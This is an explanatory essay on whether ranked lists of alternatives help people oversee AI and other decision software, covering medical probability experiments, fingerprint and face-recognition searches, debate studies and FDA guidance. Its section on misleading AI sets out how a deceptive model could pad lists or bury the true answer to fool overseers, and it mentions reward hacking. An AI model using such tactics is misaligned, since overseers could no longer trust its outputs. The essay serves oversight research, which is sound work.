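In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. They described a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list: appendicitis, a kidney infection and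 pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while those who saw the long list gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%. The short list omitted appendicitis, one of the first things a doctor would consider for pain in that area, so doctors did not fully account for even an obvious omission.

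The omission also changed how the remaining diagnoses compared. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis a probability of 31% and ectopic pregnancy about 19%, while doctors with the long list gave them 16% and about 15% (the ectopic pregnancy figures are calculated by subtraction). An incomplete list can therefore distort a comparison between two items that are both on it.

How much an omission matters depends on how strongly the overseer discounts unlisted answers. The Stanford doctors gave unlisted answers 72% of the weight they should have had (50/69), and the students whose list left out the starting system, ignition and mischief gave them 30% (14.0/46.8). In the scan example without cancer on the list, "none of these" should get 25%, including 15 points for cancer. At the Stanford doctors' rate, a doctor would give "none of these" 18% and cancer 11%, which still justifies a biopsy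 at the 5% threshold. At the students' rate, the doctor would give "none of these" 7.5% and cancer 4.5%, and would send the patient home. Both calculations assume that the doctor still thinks of cancer unprompted.

Redelmeier and colleagues also described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of only one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that language models make a similar mistake when they judge rival claims in separate conversations.

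The researchers conclude that people overestimate the possibilities that are specified, rather than whichever one they are asked to judge. They asked 149 medical students about the same patient's hospital stay. Half estimated his chance of surviving it and half his chance of dying, and the averages of 78% and 21% add up to 99%. If people exaggerated whatever they were asked about, the total would have been above 100%. There were only two possible outcomes, so naming one also made the other clear.

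Lists can change what doctors do as well as what they believe. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The rest read the same sentence with four serious possibilities added, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the short version, 20% chose a head scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. The study can't show which group was right. A list of frightening possibilities may prompt a necessary scan or a wasteful one, and the reader can't easily tell which without probabilities.

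These experiments measured what people believed or recommended, and none involved an AI. The closest evidence on AI lists comes from a study by Harada and colleagues, in which physicians did somewhat worse with a list that lacked the right diagnosis than with no list. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that support theory predicts.

### Does a line for "none of these" help?

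A blank line for "other" isn't enough, since people in both the fault-tree and the Stanford experiments had one and still gave it too little probability. The line may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment had a group without it. If an AI states the probability that the answer isn't on its list, the overseer can read that number instead of estimating it. An accurate number would correct the mistake that the students and doctors made.

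No experiment seems to have compared overseers who saw an AI's list with a probability for "none of these" to overseers who saw the same list without one. Support theory gives some reason to doubt that the number alone would make overseers consider what the list leaves out. An overseer may accept "none of these: 10%" but give it little thought because, unlike the other lines, it doesn't bring to mind a particular disease to test for.

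The number may also be wrong. Puri and colleagues' model tended to leave no residual on trivia questions, even though its lists usually left out the right answer. It is safer to estimate the residual from the AI's record on similar cases. If its lists left out the right answer in 20 of the last 100 such cases, the screen can show that figure, whatever residual the model outputs. Like the coverage of prediction sets, this figure is an average, so it could be far too low for an unusual patient.

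Another option is to name some of what the residual contains. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend dividing broad categories into specific possibilities so that doctors compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, which they think could reduce overconfidence. In a later experiment on search and rescue, 32 men with experience in planning searches estimated the chance that a missing person was outside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person might have left the area gave a higher estimate than those who first considered what might have happened inside it. This supports the idea that naming possibilities changes people's judgments, but the missing person was fictional, so we can't tell whether the higher estimate was better. If naming possibilities can make them seem more probable than they are, a residual with many examples could get too much weight instead of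 too little.

### Fingerprints near the top of the list

Police forces search fingerprint databases with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which compares a print from a crime scene with those on file and lists similar prints, most similar first. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and decides whether they came from the same finger. When the right print is on the list, it is usually first, so examiners learn to expect a match there.

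In an experiment published in 2012, researchers slipped 3,680 altered lists of 15 prints each into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who made 55,200 comparisons in total. Some lists did not contain the matching print. In the others, the researchers placed it sometimes at the top and sometimes far down.

The position of the matching print affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications, in which an examiner declares that two prints from different people match, were more common near the top of the list. Examiners made such errors even when the true match was further down the same list. Similarly, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often followed a wrong first diagnosis when the right one was second.

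It was reasonable for examiners to consider rank, because in normal work the top print is more likely to match. The researchers made rank unreliable by moving the matches, so the experiment probably overstates how often it misleads examiners in ordinary casework. But a court expects the examiner's conclusion to come from the prints. If the conclusion also reflects the machine's ranking, agreement between examiner and machine looks like two separate pieces of evidence but partly counts the same evidence twice. Any overseer whose job is to check an AI independently has the same problem.

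One remedy is to shuffle the list and hide the scores. This adds no work for an examiner who must compare every print anyway. For an overseer who stops at the first success, the added work depends on how much the ranking helps. On the scan list, checking the three named candidates in order takes 1.8 checks on average. Random order takes 2.1, because the right answer is in second place on average when it is on the list, and the overseer must make all three checks in the 10% of cases when it isn't. That is little extra work for an independent opinion. With 15 candidates and the right one nearly always first, shuffling would raise the average from about one check to about eight.

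### Faces that all look alike

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares their photograph with existing passport photographs and lists the closest matches. A staff member must check that none of them shows the applicant under another name, which could mean fraud. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes this procedure and investigates which staff should do the check, because earlier work had found that passport officers were very poor at it on average.

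The earlier work, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), reported an experiment in which people checked candidate lists from a large passport database. They made errors on more than 50% of adult faces and more than 60% of children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points, so better performance is possible, but practice alone evidently didn't produce it.

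The error rates were notably higher than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. A likely reason is that the software fills the candidate list with the most similar faces from an entire database, so even the wrong candidates resemble the applicant. In a simple face-matching test, photographs of different people may look quite different. Better software finds closer lookalikes, which makes the wrong candidates harder to reject.

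The same could happen with an AI's list of diagnoses or explanations. A strong model's wrong alternatives will fit most of the evidence, which makes the right one harder to pick out. If the list contains the right answer 95% of the time and the reader picks it out in only half of those cases, the reader ends up with the right answer 47.5% of the time. Judging the system only by how often the list contains the right answer would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

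A list of the closest matches also looks much the same whether or not it contains a true match. For an honest applicant, every face on the list belongs to someone else, but the software can always find a closest match. Users of such lists need to be willing to reject every candidate.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, which he had not committed. The police had sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose software searched a database of photographs and produced a ranked list of candidates. An old driving-licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the list. An analyst picked it out, and Detroit police received his name as a lead.

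The damage arose because the detective received one name instead of a list of uncertain alternatives, and so could not see that the software had ranked eight other people as more similar to the thief. The order of the list did not cause this error, since the analyst had passed over those eight candidates.

The police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the video. She picked Williams. Her choice was not separate confirmation, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing him with the same video was likely to see that resemblance too. If one person in a million looks enough like a given thief to fool a witness, a database with photographs of ten million people contains about ten such lookalikes, and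 face-recognition software is very good at finding them.

The line-up was itself a list without the right answer. The police knew the other five men were innocent, so if Williams was innocent too, the thief wasn't in it. A witness shown a line-up like that can avoid a mistake only by choosing nobody.

Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before his release, and prosecutors dropped the case. He sued, and the city agreed to new rules in a June 2024 settlement. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on face recognition alone. They also need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before moving from a face-recognition lead to a photo line-up. These rules address the double counting because they require evidence that doesn't depend on how similar two faces look.

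### Programmers and ranked lines of code

Fault-localisation tools also give programmers a ranked list. Such a tool runs a program's tests and ranks its lines of code by how strongly each is associated with failed tests. The programmer is supposed to read down the list until the faulty line appears. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso questioned one assumption behind these tools, that a programmer who looks at the faulty line in isolation will understand the fault and be able to fix it.

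Researchers had usually scored the tools by the share of the code a programmer would have to read to reach the fault. In one of Parnin and Orso's tasks, the faulty line ranked 83rd in a program of 4,408 lines, which is excellent by this measure because the programmer has to read less than 2% of the code. But that still means reading 82 other lines first, and the participants jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the fault, instead of working down it in order. Those who reached the faulty line often failed to recognise it and kept searching. Moving the line from 83rd place to 16th for other participants made no clear difference.

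Order therefore mattered to the fingerprint examiners but not noticeably to these programmers, perhaps because an examiner can judge each print by itself, while a line of code may look harmless until one understands the surrounding program. Sixteenth place may also still be too far down the list for most people. The study was small, with student participants, two faults in two small programs, and a nine-year-old ranking method. A later study with 17 debugging tasks found that such a tool can weaken programmers' own ability to find faults, because its suggestions interfere with the help they need.

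In the scan example, the overseer could check each candidate reliably, so a right answer in third place was worth almost as much as one in first. The programmers had no such check, and their bare list of locations would have been more useful with an explanation of how each suspect line could have produced the failure, which they could have compared with what the program actually did.

### Thinking of alternatives and receiving them

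Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that advising people to consider more alternatives can backfire. Teachers give doctors this advice to prevent premature closure, and it is the obvious advice if people neglect what they don't see. The researchers studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once one knows it happened. Participants read about a historical conflict, learned how it had ended, and had to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently.

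People who tried to come up with ten alternatives found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They seem to have reasoned that other outcomes would have been easier to think of if they had been plausible. A second experiment supported this explanation by changing the feeling of effort directly. People who furrowed their brows while thinking of alternatives, a movement that goes with mental effort, also showed more hindsight bias.

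Slovic and colleagues call the underlying habit the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The easier an alternative is to imagine, the more likely it seems. Discussing a remote danger can therefore make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers in genetic engineering learned this in the 1970s, when they raised hypothetical risks of their work and soon regretted it.

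The backfire effect probably doesn't carry over to a list that a machine supplies, because the reader makes no effort to produce the items. Reading ten diagnoses is easy, which should make the alternatives seem more likely, as it apparently did for the students who ordered more head scans. The greater danger with a machine's long list is therefore that readers give remote possibilities too much attention. A weaker form of the backfire effect may still occur if an AI pads its list with eight far-fetched alternatives, because an overseer may conclude that nothing better exists and become more confident in the first answer. This is a guess, since Sanna and colleagues studied only alternatives that people thought of themselves.

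Their result applies more directly to procedures in which overseers write down their own ideas before seeing the AI's list. It is sensible to ask overseers for one or two serious alternatives, but asking for ten could make them more confident in their first idea just before they have to decide whether the AI is right to disagree with it.

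## Do alternatives help overseers who cannot check the answer themselves?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can recheck the scan, but someone overseeing an AI that knows more than they do may have no similar evidence to check, or may not understand it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Alternatives should be most valuable here, because the overseer is least able to think of them alone, but choosing between them also takes knowledge the overseer lacks. In experiments so far, naming a second answer has helped people little when the AI was wrong, though adding an argument for that answer has sometimes helped more.

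### Showing the AI's two best answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a list of two alternative answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gathered 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, factual research, long documents and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On the main test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of a few lay people who could search the internet was right 49.9% of the time.

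The researchers picked the questions the AI was least confident about, since human help should matter most there. For 122 of these, they compared people who worked alone, people who saw the AI's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, and people who received the question in smaller parts.

| What people received | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) | Accuracy on all 122 |
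|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| The question in parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

With the two answers, people did about as well as the AI alone, which scored 37.7%. They gained a statistically significant 17.4 points when the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions and relied too much on the AI when it was wrong.

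The list may have helped equally in both cases, because the two gains differ by about 12 points and the reported confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points for that difference. Seeing two answers did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, whereas seeing a single wrong answer did in the experiment on skin images. But no group in the two-answer experiment saw only the AI's first answer, so we can't tell what the second one added.

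There are signs that showing two candidates helped. When the AI was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and 22% of the answers they adopted were right. A suggestion could be right even when the AI was counted as wrong, because the researchers judged the AI by its most common answer over 20 runs, while participants saw two candidates. Of every hundred answers to these questions, about 13 were right because the person adopted a correct suggestion and 11 because the person rejected the suggestions.

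A correct suggestion led the majority to the right answer on 24 questions, but on 20 others the majority did not choose the correct suggestion. When those 20 were reasoning puzzles or graduate-level science questions, the correct suggestion was often the second of the two. On 15 more questions, both suggestions were wrong and misled people, although most people working alone had answered correctly.

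The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. With a long story, for example, people could use a candidate answer to find the relevant passage. The suggestions worked badly when checking was tedious, because people relied on them instead of checking. This is discouraging for overseers who can't check at all, since much of the benefit came from checks that people could do.

### Hiding the AI's answer

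The group that received questions in parts did no better than people working alone. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and asked people about the 20% of parts where its confidence was lowest. It then combined all the answers into one. Xu and colleagues suggest that this group avoided over-reliance because it did not see the AI's answers, but they also describe a screen showing the AI's answer to each part. So although the group saw no AI answer to the whole question, the experiment was not a clean test of hiding the AI's view.

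The method failed on all 17 questions about possibly deceptive assistants. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People who see only the parts an AI selects will find it hard to notice that the important part is missing.

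Asking the AI which cases need human review wouldn't have helped with deception either. Over the full set of deception questions, its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study, tested more directly whether withholding the AI's verdict helps. On cases where the AI's confidence was low, people who saw only the evidence it had gathered were right 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When its verdict was wrong, the two groups were right 64.0% and 61.5% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Le and colleagues found a similar benefit from hiding the recommendation in their experiment on house prices. However, both tasks used evidence that lay people could understand.

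### Debate and the single adviser

If the overseer can't understand the evidence, another AI might explain what is wrong with an answer. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person or weaker AI decides who is right. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer. They often assign that answer so that it is wrong half the time.

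*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Judges answered more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Making a single adviser more persuasive reduced accuracy, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

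Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave smaller gains over a single adviser and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) infers that some of debate's earlier success came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it. An overseer who can't read a million lines of code may need help finding evidence, but one who can read a proof without being able to follow it needs help evaluating it.

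In two recent experiments, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing from one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

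The second result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group happened to start well below the other group, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and the 9-point difference in final scores could easily arise by chance in groups that small. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit when weaker language models were the judges, and in some settings debate made those judges less accurate.

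Comparing debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time also favors debate, because an overseer who defers to that adviser gets only 50% accuracy. A fairer comparison lets the adviser defend the answer it would choose.

### An alternative or an advocate?

In these experiments, people with a single adviser also knew the rival answer, because they had to choose between two. Only the debate group heard someone argue for it, so the advantage of debate comes from that argument. A ranked list without arguments gives its reader roughly what the single-adviser group had.

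*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy as a baseline. In this design, the judge reads an argument for each answer, but neither advocate sees the other's argument. Researchers can compare it with debate to measure the effect of rebuttals, and with a single adviser to measure the effect of a second argument.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people with a format that resembles a list of two answers with a full argument for each. Each participant answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually right, and its own answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, and everyone could question the AI freely.

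People who read both arguments finished with 73% accuracy and the others with 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, at 75%. However, the arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer, and those who read them were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong. This is the benefit an overseer wants, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. People who read both arguments gave probabilities that scored worse than the other group's, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329.

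Some of these successes came from the AI's inconsistency. The researchers looked at 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the AI had been wrong when asked beforehand. In 20 of them, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from the AI's replies to several questions, or did both. An AI that is consistently wrong would give people fewer clues to the right answer.

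The study by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic can help a judge without arguing for another answer. The judges were AI models, and the tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed and argued for a solution it believed was correct. In the debate condition, a critic examined the solution and could agree or disagree. For three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right solutions about as often as without the critic.

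A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and judges tended to repeat its objections instead of checking them. In preliminary tests, a second independent adviser was not a reliable substitute for the critic. A reason to doubt the first answer may therefore be more useful than another answer. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on five pairings and no human judges.

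An advocate can also make a false answer more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answers. Arguments for false claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Overseers who can't check an answer will mostly lack that confidence, so they depend on an opponent to expose the false argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that even with an opponent, manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts about 9 points towards the side that used it.

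### Scientist AI

A debate ends with the overseer choosing one answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, Scientist AI, that would avoid this choice. It would generate many theories that could explain the available data and weight each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. It would then answer a question by averaging the theories' predictions using those weights.

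Suppose three theories about a proposed action have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of serious harm under them is 1%, 10% and 90%, respectively. An AI that commits to the most likely theory reports a 1% risk, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 12.6%. Most of that risk comes from the least likely theory. An overseer who can't tell which theory is right can still set a limit on acceptable risk, and the system can block any action that exceeds it, including actions that other AI systems propose.

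The proposal is also meant to remove the AI's reasons to mislead. The AI's designers would train it only to explain a fixed set of data, and would never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. The AI would treat "someone wrote that this is true" and "this is true" as separate statements, so that it doesn't just learn to repeat what people say.

The most practical objection is that nobody can yet test such a system on overseers. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical safety argument, but it gives requirements for preparing the data rather than a finished procedure. Its guarantee compares the system with the best conclusions from its data, not with the truth, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes.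 If no theory on the list is right, averaging them won't produce the right one.

Honest reporting is also hard to guarantee, because a system might represent one thing internally and state another. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The 2026 paper proposes making the system state its intermediate reasons in ordinary language and use them in its predictions, so that a false reason would usually make those predictions less accurate. The paper concedes that this does not fully solve the problem, because some of what the system represents may never appear in words.

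Critics on the forum LessWrong question whether the system would have no goals. In the comments on the post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which announced the proposal, one reader points out that an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Another replies that a system that learns from the results of its actions is much more likely to steer events than one that learns only to predict, even if people act on the predictions. Bengio has since told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his presentations, which stressed the absence of agency, "could have been better".

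Another post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that laboratories whose systems can explore the world will move faster than those whose systems cannot. It adds that a system that only answers questions might still recommend building a dangerous agent, and that no system can learn causes without acting. This last claim seems too strong, since the training data would include the results of experiments that people have already run. The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a safer system does not protect people if its users switch to a faster one.

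### Lists from a misleading AI

The errors so far have mostly been honest ones, but a list might also expose an AI that is trying to mislead its overseer. Such an AI can leave the truth out of a single answer, but if it has to give a list, it must either include the truth, which gives the overseer a lead, or omit it, which lowers its coverage. The overseer can track coverage over time.

The AI has two obvious ways around this. It can rank a wrong answer first and fill the other places with alternatives so weak that the overseer dismisses them. Or it can put the right answer near the bottom with a tiny probability, so that its list still appears to cover the truth. The second approach would probably work on many overseers, since the radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues often missed a right answer in second place even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

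A ranked list is a weaker check when the AI that wrote a wrong answer also wrote the alternatives and the reasons for each. An overseer can reduce that AI's control by getting candidates from another model or a person, or by asking a separate critic to attack the first answer. Developers can also have models argue against each other during training. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, in which models learn to earn rewards without doing the task properly. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge instead.

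None of the experiments above asked an AI to write a misleading ranked list. In the closest ones, an adviser had to defend a wrong answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' mistakes in one such experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests that a misleading list would do the most harm through the reasons it gives or omits for each item.

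Overseers can detect a habit of misleading by scoring the AI's probabilities, if the truth eventually comes out. Suppose an AI gives cancer a 1% probability on scans where it should give 15%. Among 40 such scans, about six patients will turn out to have cancer. The chance of seeing at least three cases is 95%, but it would be under 1% if the AI's figure were right. Scoring can also expose weak alternatives added as filler, if the AI gives them 10% each and they almost never prove correct. Overseers have much less to score when a list has no probabilities, and they cannot tell from any score whether the AI was lying or just badly calibrated.

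An AI that misleads only in rare, important cases is much harder to catch this way. If it gives cancer a probability of 1% instead of 15% on one scan in a thousand, its average Brier penalty for that item rises by only about 0.00002, which is a weak deterrent.

Overseers can use spot checks, in which an expert thoroughly investigates a random sample of cases, without waiting for the truth to emerge. *Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two figures: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose experts check 5% of cases and recognise 80% of the misleading lists they examine. Each misleading list then has a 4% chance of discovery. If the AI writes 50 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 87%, but if it writes only one, that list will go undetected 96% of the time. The overseer would therefore have to check every one of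 the few decisions that could do great harm, which requires someone able to check them.

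## Do regulators treat a list differently from a single answer?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for some medical software. In 2022 it decided that software offering doctors a list of options could be exempt from device regulation, while software giving one specific answer generally could not. In January 2026 it relaxed this rule for cases where only one option is appropriate. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't prescribe an output format.

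### Four criteria for exemption

In December 2016, Congress removed some software that helps doctors make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software qualifies only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

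1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

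Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Exempt software can be sold to doctors without that review. A rule about output format therefore affects which software the FDA reviews before sale. Software that produces poor lists could avoid a review that software producing a well-tested single answer had to pass.

The first criterion prevents the AI in the scan example from being exempt, whatever its output format. The FDA's examples of regulated software include a program that ranks possible diagnoses of an abnormality from its appearance in an image. However, a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software that suggests diagnoses from the report could be exempt. Output format matters only for software that works from this kind of medical information.

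### How the third criterion came to depend on format

The FDA's interpretation of the third criterion makes output format matter, although none of the four criteria mentions how many answers the software gives. In final guidance of September 2022, the agency interpreted "supporting or providing recommendations" as informing a doctor's judgment without replacing or directing it. Under this interpretation, software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" does not meet the criterion, because it directs what the doctor concludes or does.

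FDA officials explained the rule in a webinar the following month (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). A ranked or unranked list of diagnoses or treatments met the third criterion, as did a list of possible next steps. A specific diagnosis, a treatment plan for a particular patient or an urgent alarm did not.

The reason was automation bias, which the FDA warns can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The 2022 guidance, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), associated the bias with "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". The FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Urgency makes this worse because the doctor has no time to consider anything else, so software for time-critical decisions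 also failed the third criterion.

This is plausible, but the FDA had little evidence for it. Its guidance cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings about decision support under time pressure. If anything, the later radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues suggests the opposite, since radiologists followed wrong first answers most often when those answers came in a list. A list can also cause the second error the FDA describes, because doctors tend to neglect diagnoses that the list leaves out.

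A list could also easily satisfy the rule without helping anyone. When a webinar participant asked how many options a list needed, an official replied that the FDA didn't specify a number and that it could be "a couple, a few" or a lengthy list. She said that advice to do nothing, given alone, sounded like a single output. The third criterion set no minimum for how often the list should contain the right answer or how likely the second item should be.

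The fourth criterion is more demanding. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, method and underlying data, and how well it performed in testing. The output should also identify any missing patient information, such as a test result. In one of the FDA's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments is still a device because doctors can't read the full reports of the studies behind it or see which studies best match the patient. A ranked list with no supporting information would fail the criterion for similar reasons.

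### Risk scores under the 2022 rule

The 2022 guidance also counted a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, so it failed the third criterion. Under a separate policy, the FDA made an exception for simple calculations that doctors routinely use, such as a risk score from a clinical guideline.

Read literally, this rule might not have exempted the most informative format in the scan example. "Benign 45%, infection 30%, cancer 15%, none of these 10%" lists options, but it also gives a probability for each disease. A developer who wanted to be sure of the exemption had a reason to delete the numbers. But a doctor can't decide whether to do a biopsy from "benign, infection, cancer" alone. The rule was intended to make doctors consider alternatives, but it may have discouraged developers from showing how likely each one was.

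### The complaint about artificial choice

The 2022 guidance was unpopular with industry. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that it "set a dismal record for pushback". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably doesn't contain. A single recommendation counts under the third criterion, which doesn't require several.

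The law firm Frier Levitt describes another complaint, that the rule pushed developers to add artificial choices. Suppose guidelines recommend three antibiotics for an infection and a patient's allergies rule out two of them. Software that names the remaining drug gives the right advice, but under the 2022 rule its developer had to either add an option that no doctor should choose or accept regulation as a device. A hurried doctor might pick the extra option, and one who sees many such fillers may learn to ignore the second option even when it is right. Language models padded their lists when training rewarded them for coverage, and a rule that favors lists over single answers gives developers a similar incentive.

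The old rule was easier to check, because anyone can count the items on a list, while deciding whether a patient really has only one reasonable option takes medical judgment. It also ensured that doctors saw a second option when the software rated a wrong answer as highly likely. Whether that was worth the filler items depends on how often the second option is right, which the FDA did not ask developers to measure.

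### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. The agency still holds that software giving one specific output fails the third criterion. But "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides for an FDA town hall). This means it does not intend to enforce the device rules against that software.

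FDA Law Blog calls the change "a bit confusing", with some justice. The FDA kept the rule against single outputs but deleted the rule's main justification, a sentence contrasting them with lists. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the discussion of automation bias is now under the fourth criterion, where it supports the rule about urgent decisions. The formats also still differ legally. Congress exempted qualifying lists, but software that gives a single answer is still a device, and the FDA has only chosen not to enforce its requirements. Because the guidance setting out that choice doesn't bind the agency, a cautious developer might still prefer a list.

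Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that writes differential diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show several diagnoses, or only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and a doctor reviews and finalises the result. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against this program, but it will continue to regulate software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images or heart tracings. That software also fails the first criterion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

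Their three examples of risk prediction are all programs that estimate a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack.

| What the program does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Does the same but also uses genetic data of no established relevance | Regulated, because it fails the first and second criteria |
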